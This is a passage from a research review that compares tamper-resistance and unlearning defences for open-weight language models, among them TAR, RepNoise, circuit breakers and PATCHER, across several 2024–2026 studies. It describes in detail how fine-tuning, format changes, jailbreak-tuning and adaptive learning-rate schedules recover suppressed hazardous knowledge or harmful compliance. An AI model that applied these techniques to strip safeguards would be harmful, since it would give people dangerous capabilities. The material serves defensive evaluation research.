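$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of simulated attacks, and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after one of them. The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model fails on the forbidden subject. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ adds the usual language-modeling loss on the retain set to the squared distance between the model's activations and those it had before the loop began. The two $\lambda$s weight these losses, and for biology they were 4 and 1.

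To minimise the first term exactly, the software would have to work out how a small change in the original weights affects the outcome of a 64-step attack, which means tracing the change through all 64 steps. That is impractical for a model with 8 billion weights, so TAR uses a shortcut called a straight-through estimator. Write the attacked weights as the original weights plus a displacement, $\theta' = \theta + \Delta(\theta)$. The displacement depends on $\theta$, but the estimator treats it as a constant, which gives

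$$\nabla_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta') \;\approx\; \nabla_{\theta'}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta').$$

TAR calculates which way the attacked weights should move to make the attacked model fail more badly, then moves the original weights that way instead. Suppose a model has a single weight of 2.0, an attack moves it to 2.3, and the attacked model would fail more badly at 2.2. TAR would lower the original weight to 1.9, on the assumption that the next attack will again add 0.3 and bring it to 2.2.

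The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a lot. An attacker who fine-tunes on forbidden text lowers the model's cross-entropy, which for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Earlier work on protecting smaller models tried to make the cross-entropy after the attack as high as possible. But cross-entropy has no upper limit, since $p$ can be arbitrarily close to zero, so training can become unstable. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode during the first few steps while the loss at later steps stayed low, so an attacker who kept fine-tuning would have recovered the knowledge.

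They therefore maximised entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all the tokens $v$ in its vocabulary, whichever one is right:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v.$$

Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. Llama-3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is $\log 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$. Because of this limit, training can't keep gaining by raising entropy only at the first few steps of the attack, which may be why it went on to raise entropy at later steps. By the end of training, the attacked model's entropy was high at all 64 steps.

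### Results on biology

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the finished biology model in 26 ways, each with three random seeds. The attacks ran for 500 steps, nearly eight times as long as the simulated ones, and differed in their training text, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and whether they changed all the weights or used LoRA adapters. The table gives accuracy in percent. The middle column covers WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. RMU is the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP.

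| Model | Retained subjects (MMLU) | Biology before attack | Biology after attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Random Mapping alone | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| TAR without Random Mapping | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| TAR with $\lambda_{\text{TR}} = 1$ | 62.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 |
| TAR with $\lambda_{\text{TR}} = 4$ | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

RMU and TAR look similar before the attacks. Fine-tuning then brings RMU most of the way back to the undefended score, while TAR rises by only 7.1 points. However, TAR also loses 12.6 points on subjects the model was supposed to keep. Lowering $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ reduces this loss but also weakens the protection.

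The model without Random Mapping shows why the last column is poor evidence of removal. It answered 47.3% of the biology questions correctly before any attack, so it evidently still had some of the knowledge. An attack that trained it further on mostly biological text, to teach it the subject, instead lowered its score to 35.5%. Tamirisa and colleagues also note that when TAR kept biology accuracy low after an attack, accuracy on the retained subjects was low too. Fine-tuning seems to damage a TAR model, which would keep the score down whether or not the weights held the knowledge when the attack began. Tamirisa and colleagues reply that preserving general ability is the attacker's problem. That is reasonable for a defence, since a broken model is of little use to anyone, but it doesn't show that the knowledge has gone.

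Ordinary users can still fine-tune the model if they avoid forbidden material. Training on economics texts raised accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while biology accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

Protection also depended on which attacks the training had simulated. One attack that mixed retained and forbidden text brought an earlier version of the model back to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step attack of this kind to the simulated set, the 500-step attack reached only 29.7%. They take this as a sign that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. However, none of the six simulated biology attacks used LoRA, and the finished model's protection against LoRA was uneven.

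### Small changes to the attack

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-tested TAR alongside RepNoise (Representation Noising), a defence that Rosati and colleagues published the same year. RepNoise targets harmful question-answering. It trains the activations for harmful questions and answers to resemble random noise at every layer, and raises the model's prediction loss on the harmful answers. According to its designers, this removes information about harmful representations. They reported that a defended Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

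Qi and colleagues attacked the models that the two teams had released and stayed largely within the threats each team had said its defence could handle. Their attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps. TAR's designers claimed at the time that it resisted up to 5,000 steps, and they had tested it against 28 attacks.

Chance affected the results. The RepNoise team's code presented the training examples in a fixed order, so repeating an attack always gave the same outcome. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one under the same attack. They also repeated three of the TAR team's attacks five times each. The TAR team had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third reached about 45% on WMDP biology. In the new runs, the best of five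 exceeded 60% for all three attacks. The original figures fell within the range of the new ones, so the first tests were not wrong, but each had recorded only one draw from a wide distribution. An attacker can run the same attack five times and keep the best model, using five times as much compute.

Tamirisa and colleagues later found a software fault that had hidden this variation. The software ignored the seeds they set and used a default, so their tests used example orders that had already been used in TAR's training. After fixing this, they ran a 1,000-step attack with five different orders. Protection held for about 500 steps in all five and varied after that. The 35.2% average in their revised paper comes from 500-step attacks, so it is compatible with recovery to over 60% at 1,000 steps. The main change is that they now claim resistance to hundreds of steps rather than thousands.

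The training software also mattered. Qi and colleagues replaced each team's own fine-tuning code with a widely used library and kept the settings the same. Attacks on TAR generally became more stable and more successful, and RepNoise became as vulnerable as a model with no defence. The RepNoise team's code had trained the model to predict every token in an example, including the question and the padding that fills out short examples, which probably weakened the attack. Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data for training and attacking the model, but they kept this data so that their results would be comparable. Because of this overlap, an attack could raise the harmfulness score partly by teaching the model answers to the test questions. These runs are therefore better evidence that RepNoise is fragile than that the original ability had survived.

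Qi and colleagues also looked at why TAR worked. When they plotted the attacker's loss, they saw a sharp spike in the first few steps, where the gradients were extremely large. They suspect that these gradients change the weights so much that they wreck the model, which would explain why fine-tuning lowered biology accuracy in the version of TAR without Random Mapping. If so, an attacker could get round the defence by taking smaller steps at the start. Qi and colleagues modified one of the original attacks so that the learning rate rose over 100 steps instead of 30 and then fell gradually. The spike largely disappeared, and the attack recovered most of the model's biology accuracy far more consistently.

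That modified attack was adaptive because it exploited a weakness specific to TAR. The LoRA attack was not adaptive, and the TAR team had itself reported that LoRA largely broke the defence. The LoRA result had little effect on the headline figure because only two of the original 28 attacks used LoRA, while 20 were variations of fine-tuning on the same biology dataset. Such averages can hide complete failures. If 23 of 26 attacks left accuracy at 30% and the other three restored it to 70%, the average would be 34.6%, even though an attacker would use one of the three that worked.

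### The same questions in a different format

All of these attacks change the weights, so it is debatable whether they recovered old knowledge or taught it again. Another test by Qi and colleagues avoids this ambiguity because it involves no training.

The standard WMDP test presents each question as plain text and takes the most likely letter as the model's answer. On this test, the first released TAR biology model scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in Llama-3's chat format. The model then tended to answer in sentences that did not begin with a letter, so they had GPT-4o and human labellers separately record which option each answer chose. Accuracy rose to more than 45% with either set of labels.

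To see what this means, suppose the model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

An accuracy of 45% corresponds to answering about 27% of questions from knowledge ($k \approx 0.27$), and the undefended model's 70.5% corresponds to about 61% ($k \approx 0.61$). By this rough calculation, the model could still answer over 40% as many questions from knowledge as before TAR.

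The conversation format contains no biology, and GPT-4o and the labellers only identified which answer the model chose. The knowledge must therefore have been in the weights while the model was scoring 25% on the standard test. Qi and colleagues changed both the format and the way of reading the answer, so the result does not show how much each contributed. It still shows that the knowledge had not been removed, because a model without it would score at chance in any format.

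Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to their retain set, which included instructions and responses containing a significant amount of material from the forget set. Training had probably suppressed biology in plain text while preserving it in conversation. They cleaned the data and trained a second version by the same procedure. When Qi and colleagues tested this version, changing the format no longer raised its score. The failure therefore came from the data in one training run and is not inherent in the algorithm.

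This result still matters for interpreting removal tests. The first model had kept its low score through most of a large set of fine-tuning attacks, each lasting hundreds of steps or more, yet a change of format with no training brought out knowledge that those attacks had missed. Fine-tuning causes a TAR model to break down, and testing a broken model can't show what knowledge it had before.

The second version passed the format test, but that didn't settle whether its knowledge was gone. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it for 1,000 steps on the retain set, which TAR was supposed to leave alone and should contain none of the forgotten material. Accuracy on WMDP biology largely returned. However, a language model had sorted passages into the retain and forget sets by whether they concerned cell biology, so some forbidden material may have ended up in the retain set. A few such passages seem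 unlikely to explain so large a recovery, but that possibility makes the test less clean than one using text on an unrelated subject.

For RepNoise, Qi and colleagues did use unrelated examples. Fine-tuning on sets of 100 harmless questions and answers largely restored the model's harmful answers. Some of these sets gave the model a different persona and tone, which could have taught it to comply. But none of the sets could have taught it the content of the harmful answers, so the weights still held that information, whatever RepNoise had done to the activations.

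### What TAR did to the rest of the model

Tamirisa and colleagues measured how much TAR reduced the model's general capabilities mainly with MMLU, where the model only has to choose a letter. Qi and colleagues used a wider range of tests. The table shows some of their results, in percent, for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the two released biology models.

| Test | Original | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
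|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests answered) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

A drop of about 10 points on MMLU hid the loss of nearly all ability to solve school mathematics problems. Qi and colleagues found that the models' written answers were often nonsense. The second model also gave garbled replies to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" much more often than the first. Cleaning the retain set had closed the gap in the conversation format, but the model's restrictions now covered more of biology.

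The last two rows cover harmful requests in general. Both TAR models complied with more of these requests than the original model did, possibly because the extra training had eroded refusals that Llama-3 had learned earlier. A developer who looked only at WMDP would not have seen that TAR had weakened a safeguard unrelated to the knowledge it restricted.

These side effects also weaken the case that TAR removes knowledge selectively. A model that has trouble writing coherent text will do badly on many tests of knowledge, so some of its failures on biology may have the same cause as its failures on arithmetic.

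### Running the attack for longer

Qi and colleagues had changed several features of the attacks on two defences. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) examined more defences and mainly varied the length of the attack. They classified fifteen methods by how each tries to stop an attacker. Most, including TAR and RepNoise, try to make harmful fine-tuning ineffective. The others try to make such fine-tuning destroy the model's general ability, leaving it useless to the attacker.

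They argue that all fifteen share the weakness of assuming a limited attacker. Some protect against changes to the weights or activations up to a certain size. Others disrupt the activations that harmful text produces at the time of training, simulate a short attack as TAR does, or tie harmful learning to a loss of ability. Once the weights are public, nothing keeps an attacker within those limits, and enough training should carry the model past them. This is a plausible reason to expect protection to wear off, but it can't be used to predict when. TAR's protection, for example, held for about 500 steps, although its simulated attacks lasted 64.

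To test the prediction, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four open models. They fine-tuned each defended model with LoRA at three learning rates, each time making three passes over 9,000 harmful requests and answers. That made 72 runs of 3,375 steps each. They measured general ability and harmfulness at 21 points in every run, using the StrongREJECT scorer for harmfulness. They fine-tuned and tested the undefended models in the same way.

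Harmfulness was higher at the end than at the start in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. Because that count includes increases as small as 0.022, a comparison with the undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. In most runs harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, as it did in the undefended model, so many of the defences didn't even delay the increase much.

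Some runs with VAA, a defence that gives extra weight to the safety examples on which the model does worst, went differently. On the model Zephyr, harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 throughout, but general ability was poor from the start, at 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. On another model, Qwen3, harmfulness reached 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, so an attacker who wanted a capable assistant would have gained little from that run.

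Each run used only one seed, which is a limitation given what Qi and colleagues had found about seeds, although a pattern across 72 runs is unlikely to be due to chance. TAR and RepNoise were not among the six defences tested. The results show how long protection lasts, but not whether any of the six defences had removed anything, because the models may have learned to comply afresh from the nine thousand harmful answers.

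### A defence trained on longer attacks

If TAR's weakness is that its simulated attacks are too short, a developer could simulate longer ones. TAR makes this expensive because it runs a new attack for every outer step. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a cheaper method called PATCHER, which reuses each attack many times. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. For the next 1,000 steps it trains the original model to give safe answers both as it is and with $\delta$ added:

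$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta).$$

PATCHER then runs a new attack and repeats the cycle, 15 times in all, with $\alpha = 0.5$.

The paper includes a proof of why longer simulated attacks should help. Let $\sigma$ be the relative error in the direction in which the defender moves the weights, compared with the ideal direction for resisting an attack of $T_{\text{test}}$ steps. If the simulated attack lasts $T_{\text{train}}$ steps and both attacks use a small enough learning rate $\eta$, then

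$$\sigma \;\leq\; \eta\,\big[\,M_- T_{\text{test}} + M_+ G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\,\big] + O(\eta^2).$$

$M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how quickly the gradients of the attacker's and defender's losses can change, and $G$ limits the size of the first gradient relative to the second. The second term shrinks as the simulated attack approaches the length of the real one. The first term comes from the straight-through shortcut, which treats the attack's displacement as fixed, and it grows with the length of the real attack. It remains even if the developer simulates the full attack, so the developer would still be following an approximate direction.

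The main test fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps on a mix of 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. After this attack, the model complied with 56.0% of the harmful requests in the benchmark AdvBench if it had been given ordinary safety training, and with 18.2% if it had been given PATCHER. On two other benchmarks, PATCHER reduced the rate from 38.8% to 18.1% and from 58.6% to 26.5%. These rates are averages over five seeds. PATCHER kept its advantage as the number of attack steps increased on a fixed set of examples. This is the best evidence against a general rule that longer training defeats any defence.

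The size of PATCHER's advantage depends heavily on the judge. With Qwen3-Max judging which answers were harmful, PATCHER's average over the three benchmarks was about 30 percentage points lower than that of ordinary safety training. PATCHER still did best with each of the four other language models tried as judges, but its lead over ordinary safety training was only 3 to 6 points.

In the same comparison, a TAR model complied with 91.2% of AdvBench requests after the attack, far more than the model with ordinary safety training did. This TAR model was trained with the method's recipe for refusals, but each step of the simulated attacks used 4 examples instead of the 64 that Tamirisa and colleagues used. The result is therefore weak evidence about the biology model.

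PATCHER and the study by Zloczower and colleagues report results that seem to conflict, but their attacks differed in more than length. The next table compares the main attacks in this case. The fourth column gives steps times examples per step, so it counts an example every time the attack uses it.

| Attack | Steps | Examples per step | Examples in total | Forbidden or harmful material | Weights changed |
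|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues, on TAR | 500 | 64 in most | 32,000 | All, in most attacks | All, or LoRA in two |
| Qi and colleagues, on TAR | 1,000 | 64 in most | 64,000 | All, or none | All, or LoRA in one |
| Zloczower and colleagues | 3,375 | 8 | 27,000 | All | LoRA |
| PATCHER's main test | 2,000 | 4 | 8,000 | One-fifth | All |

PATCHER's main test showed the model about 1,600 harmful examples, counting repeats, while the tests by Zloczower and colleagues showed it 27,000. The tests differed much less in their number of steps. PATCHER's developers also found that their defence weakened as the attacker's dataset grew, and their main test used only 200 distinct harmful examples, compared with 9,000 in the tests by Zloczower and colleagues. The two papers tested different defences, so nobody yet knows how well PATCHER would resist the longer attack.

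The same problem arises in the simulated attacks. PATCHER's attacks run for 300 steps, almost five times as many as TAR's 64. But PATCHER uses 4 examples per step, for a total of 1,200, while TAR uses 64 per step, for a total of 4,096. Whether PATCHER trains against stronger attacks than TAR therefore depends on whether one measures strength by steps or by examples.

A fine-tuning test can also be too weak to show whether a defence works. In one LoRA attack at a low learning rate, the model trained with PATCHER complied with an average of 0.7% of harmful requests, but the model with ordinary safety training complied with only 1.3%, so the attack barely worked on either. A tester needs to run the same attack on a model without the defence before treating a low score as a success.

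Passing a fine-tuning test therefore shows resistance only to the budget, seeds and recipe that the tester used. PATCHER's 18.2% was measured after 2,000 steps on one mixture of examples at one learning rate. When its developers raised the learning rate fivefold, the average across the three benchmarks rose from about 21% to 64.4%. PATCHER still did better than ordinary safety training, which reached 79.9%, but the attacked PATCHER model now complied with most harmful requests.

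## The same models under many attacks

Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers mainly against prompt attacks, and Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR mainly against fine-tuning. Each method did well on the kind of attack it was designed for. To find out whether either defence is better overall, researchers have to run the same attacks on both.

### Refusals before and after fine-tuning

The TAR paper contains one such comparison. Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR not only to restrict knowledge but also to protect the refusals of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training again simulated 64-step fine-tuning attacks, this time on harmful answers. It aimed to find weights that would still make a refusal more likely than a harmful answer after such an attack.

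They then attacked the finished model and four others in five ways. Every attack changed all the weights and made ten passes over the same 541 conversations, in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. This took roughly 170 or 340 steps, depending on the batch size. Before and after the attacks, they ran jailbreak prompts from HarmBench and recorded the attack success rate (ASR) in percent. The prompts were a fixed set, not tuned to any particular model.

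| Defence | Base model | MT-Bench | ASR before fine-tuning | Average ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | Llama-3-8B | 8.0 | 1.4 | 84.8 |
| Ordinary refusal training | Llama-3-8B | 8.1 | 14.7 | 72.5 |
| RepNoise | Llama-2-7B | 6.2 | 18.8 | 74.5 |
| R2D2 (trained against GCG) | Zephyr-7B | 6.0 | 25.0 | 78.3 |
| TAR | Llama-3-8B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 63.9 |

Fine-tuning moved RR from first place to last and TAR from last to first, while the other three kept their order. RepNoise and R2D2 use other base models, so their figures reflect those models as well as the defences. The three Llama-3 models allow a cleaner comparison, and fine-tuning reversed their order.

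TAR's win is modest. The attacked model still complied with almost two-thirds of the requests, and before the attacks it had complied more than twice as often as the model with ordinary refusal training. Tamirisa and colleagues say resistance to prompts was not their priority and suggest combining TAR with a safeguard such as RR.

Oddly, RR ended up 12 points worse than ordinary refusal training. This may be because RR had partly replaced refusals with garbled text, so fewer refusals remained once fine-tuning made the text coherent again. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. All five attacks also used the same conversations, so the gap might be smaller with other data.

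The rise from 1.4% to 84.8% is strong evidence that RR had not removed the ability to give harmful answers. Fine-tuning on 541 examples could have taught the model to comply, but those examples probably did not contain the information needed to answer most of the HarmBench requests.

### Eight unlearning methods, eleven attacks

Che and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, which tested knowledge instead of refusals. They applied eight methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each time trying to remove the biology knowledge that WMDP tests, and saved eight versions of the model at equal intervals during each training run. They also included a TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released, for a total of 65 models.

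Five of their eleven attacks changed only the input: three automatic searches for strings of tokens, a language model that proposed additions to the prompt, and one prompt written by hand. The other six, which they call tampering attacks, were an embedding-space attack, a similar attack on the activations at a later layer, the deletion of 15% of the weights, and three fine-tuning attacks, one on harmless encyclopedia text and two on biology papers.

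Their reason for tampering even with models that users can't alter comes from safety engineering. Buildings have to withstand several times the expected load because testers can't foresee everything. Similarly, an attack on the weights may reveal a weakness that a prompt could exploit, even if nobody has found that prompt yet.

Four of the methods have not come up before. GradDiff trains a model to predict forbidden text badly and other text well. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) trains a model to write as if it were ignorant of the forbidden subject. PB&J (PullBack & proJect) changes the activations in the way that does the most damage on forbidden text and the least on other text. Latent adversarial training (LAT), which Che and colleagues combined with RMU, disturbs the activations during training so that the model learns to withstand such changes.

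The table gives WMDP biology accuracy as a fraction, so guessing scores 0.25. MT-Bench scores are divided by ten. The last column is the combined score defined earlier, which is 1 for a model that scores no better than guessing on WMDP and keeps all its general ability. Each row describes the version with the highest combined score.

| Method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench | Combined score |
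|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RMU with LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

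Without an attack, all eight methods look successful. The best input attack raises RR's accuracy by only 0.02, ranking it second of the eight, but the best tampering attack raises its accuracy to 0.66, and it drops to sixth. RMU ranks sixth under the best input attack and second under the best tampering attack. ELM has the lowest accuracy before the attacks, but the best tampering attack brings it level with the undefended model.

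TAR has by far the lowest accuracy after tampering, at 0.36. However, its MT-Bench score fell from 0.78 to 0.12, and Che and colleagues found on reading the answers that the TAR and GradDiff models often struggled to write fluently. The combined score gives MT-Bench half the weight in general ability, with a quarter each for MMLU and AGIEval, another multiple-choice test. By this measure TAR's general ability dropped from about 0.65 to 0.27, so its score is

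$$\frac{(0.70 - 0.28) - (0.65 - 0.27)}{0.70 - 0.25} \approx 0.09.$$

The TAR model's general ability fell almost as much as its ability in biology. Hardly anyone could use such a model, so its resistance to tampering is worth little. The general damage may also account for part of its low biology score.

The TAR row may not fairly represent the method as its designers ran it. Eight of the nine TAR models came from a shortened version, with 200 outer steps and simulated attacks of 16 steps, while Tamirisa and colleagues used 750 outer steps and attacks of 64 steps. But Qi and colleagues had already seen garbled answers from the full-length models, so the shorter training is probably not the main cause.

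The clearest sign that the other methods had suppressed the knowledge comes from the smallest fine-tuning attack, a single step on 64 passages from non-hazardous biology papers. It raised WMDP accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. One step on such material can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of specialist questions, so those answers must have been in the weights already. (Che and colleagues describe all their fine-tuning attacks as taking at most 16 steps, although their list of settings includes some of 50.)

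The most effective attacks were also among those that needed the least computation. By the paper's count, a fine-tuning attack used between 1 and 16 forward passes, while GCG used at least 5,120. The passes processed different amounts of text, so the ratio is only approximate. Still, a tester who had tried only prompt attacks would have used far more computation and concluded that RR had removed the knowledge.

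### What the correlations show

Che and colleagues also asked whether success with one attack predicts success with another. For each of the 65 models and 11 attacks, they recorded how far the attack raised WMDP accuracy. They then applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few patterns that can be mixed to reproduce most of a large table. If $a_i$ lists the 11 results for model $i$, and $\bar{a}$ is the average list, the method seeks patterns $v_1, v_2, v_3$ such that

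$$a_i \approx \bar{a} + c_{i1}v_1 + c_{i2}v_2 + c_{i3}v_3,$$

where the numbers $c$ give the amount of each pattern in that model's results. Models with a higher combined score counted for more.

Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. If the 11 attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, three patterns would have accounted for about 3/11, or 27%. Che and colleagues think this suggests that different attacks exploit related weaknesses. The input attacks were especially alike, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, so five failed input attacks provide much less evidence than five independent failures would. The largest pattern separated the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers from the other attacks.

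Part of the 89% may come from how the models were chosen, because eight versions from one training run are not independent. An early version has lost little of its biology knowledge, so no attack can restore much. A late version has lost much more, so every attack has more to restore. This alone would make the results of all 11 attacks rise and fall together, even if the attacks worked in unrelated ways.

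Next, Che and colleagues compared the better of the LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks on each model with the best of the five input attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, then supplied a prompt attack that the researchers who prepared the defended models had not seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

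These results suggest that if a short fine-tuning attack recovers little from a model of this kind, prompts will probably recover little too. Milder tampering (deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text) recovered less, but its success correlated with that of input attacks, including the institute's. Adding tampering attacks to input attacks improved predictions of the worst input attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 when the prediction used four attacks. It did not improve predictions of the average input attack.

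Fine-tuning is still not an upper limit on what prompts can do, because the institute's attack beat it on five models. A tester can't know in advance whether a new model will be like those five. The results also come from one base model and one set of questions. When Che and colleagues used a separate biology test from the institute, the success of tampering on WMDP was only weakly informative after they controlled for the models' ordinary WMDP scores.

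Results for refusal were less consistent. Che and colleagues ran similar attacks on nine published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning beat the five input attacks on all eight, but not on the ninth, which was trained to comply with everything. With only nine models, they found no clear correlation between how well tampering and input attacks worked. They also tried Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation, and fine-tuning did not generally beat it. A strong enough prompt attack can therefore match or beat a short fine-tuning attack.

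Relying on these correlations is also risky because they describe defences whose developers mostly did not train against fine-tuning. The TAR models had little weight in the analysis because their combined scores were low. Once developers train a model specifically to pass a fine-tuning test, a good score on that test may no longer be much of a guide to how well the model resists prompt attacks. The refusal version of TAR, for example, had the best ASR after fine-tuning and the worst before it.

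### TamperBench and the choice of attack settings

Comparisons like these depend on how well the testers set up each attack. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for good settings separately for each model. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, with 40 trials for each pair of model and attack (7,560 in all). They measured harmfulness with the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1.

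From the 40 trials, they kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The limit matters because the most harmful-looking settings can ruin a model's general abilities. Without it, the highest harmfulness score for Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning came from a version whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%.

Every one of the 21 models reached a score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The attacks ranked as follows, by average score:

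| Attack | Average StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning on harmful data | 0.82 |
| LoRA fine-tuning on harmful data | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style | 0.76 |

Jailbreak-tuning is fine-tuning that makes a model susceptible to one kind of jailbreak prompt. The version at the top of the table was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models. A tester who ran only that attack would have underestimated the danger on the other seven. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harmfulness, though less. The embedding-space attack was comparatively mild on models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

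That last result doesn't necessarily contradict the circuit-breaker case, in which an improved embedding-space attack succeeded on every request. The scoring, the defences and the quality of the search all differ, and *TAMPERBENCH* measured only one implementation of the attack.

The 21 models included five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, among them RR and TAR. Most of the defences made little difference after tampering. The undefended model's worst score was 0.88. CRL, which extends the circuit-breaking idea, had a worst score of 0.87, although it held up better when the fine-tuning data were harmless. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

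Hossain and colleagues found that the TAR model's score of 0.18 was due partly to formatting errors but mostly to a real loss of ability. In 22% of its answers, the model didn't give a letter as instructed, so the scoring program marked them wrong. When a language model graded the answers instead, the score rose only to 0.24. The 10% limit on lost ability was measured from each defended model's own starting point, so an attack on the TAR model could count as a success even if the attacked model scored far lower than any usable assistant.

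They also trained seven defences themselves on three base models. Two of these, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, but the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. By this measure of harm, poor general ability does not automatically protect a model.

A smaller experiment shows how much a defence's measured success can depend on the attack's budget. Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of a defence called Booster against a weak LoRA attack, limited to 64 steps on data that was 2% harmful. On Qwen3-8B, this tuning cut the score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but the score after a full-strength LoRA attack was still at least 0.82.

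Attacks vary in design as well as budget. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Step to the Side* that developers have largely tested defences against malicious fine-tuning with fixed attacks that aren't adapted to the defence. An adaptive attack is a different test even with the same number of steps, as Qi and colleagues found when they changed the learning-rate schedule for TAR.

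The conclusions of a single benchmark can also change between versions. An earlier abstract of *TamperBench* named a method called Triplet as a leading defence. The published version does not single out any defence, and concludes that current defences of this type largely fail when testers search for the best attack settings.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, rank models by a different rule. They fine-tuned eleven models on hazardous material for 500 steps. Every 100 steps, they multiplied each model's safety (its error rate on WMDP biology) by its general accuracy on three benchmarks, and they combined these products into one score for the whole attack. Latent adversarial training scored 0.321, RR 0.297 and TAR 0.145, the lowest of the eleven. An undefended Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.316, so by this rule no defence was better than RR or TAR, although the defended models used the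 slightly older Llama-3.

TAR's high safety figure in that study, 0.917, means that the model got only about 8% of the biology questions right, though guessing would give 25%. Its general accuracy was 0.144, which is also very low for multiple-choice questions. A model that has lost some knowledge should still do about as well as guessing, so this one was probably often failing to give a usable answer. By the same rule, a program that picked every answer at random would score about 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19, which is higher than TAR's score.

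### Defences against fine-tuning that fail without it

TAR resists some fine-tuning attacks, but an attacker who has the weights doesn't need to fine-tune. Two papers from 2026 test training-free tampering.

Both include a newer kind of defence, which makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) introduced the best-known example, SEAM. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the model's loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient of its loss on ordinary text. SEAM trains the model to make the cosine similarity

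$$\frac{g_h \cdot g_b}{\|g_h\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

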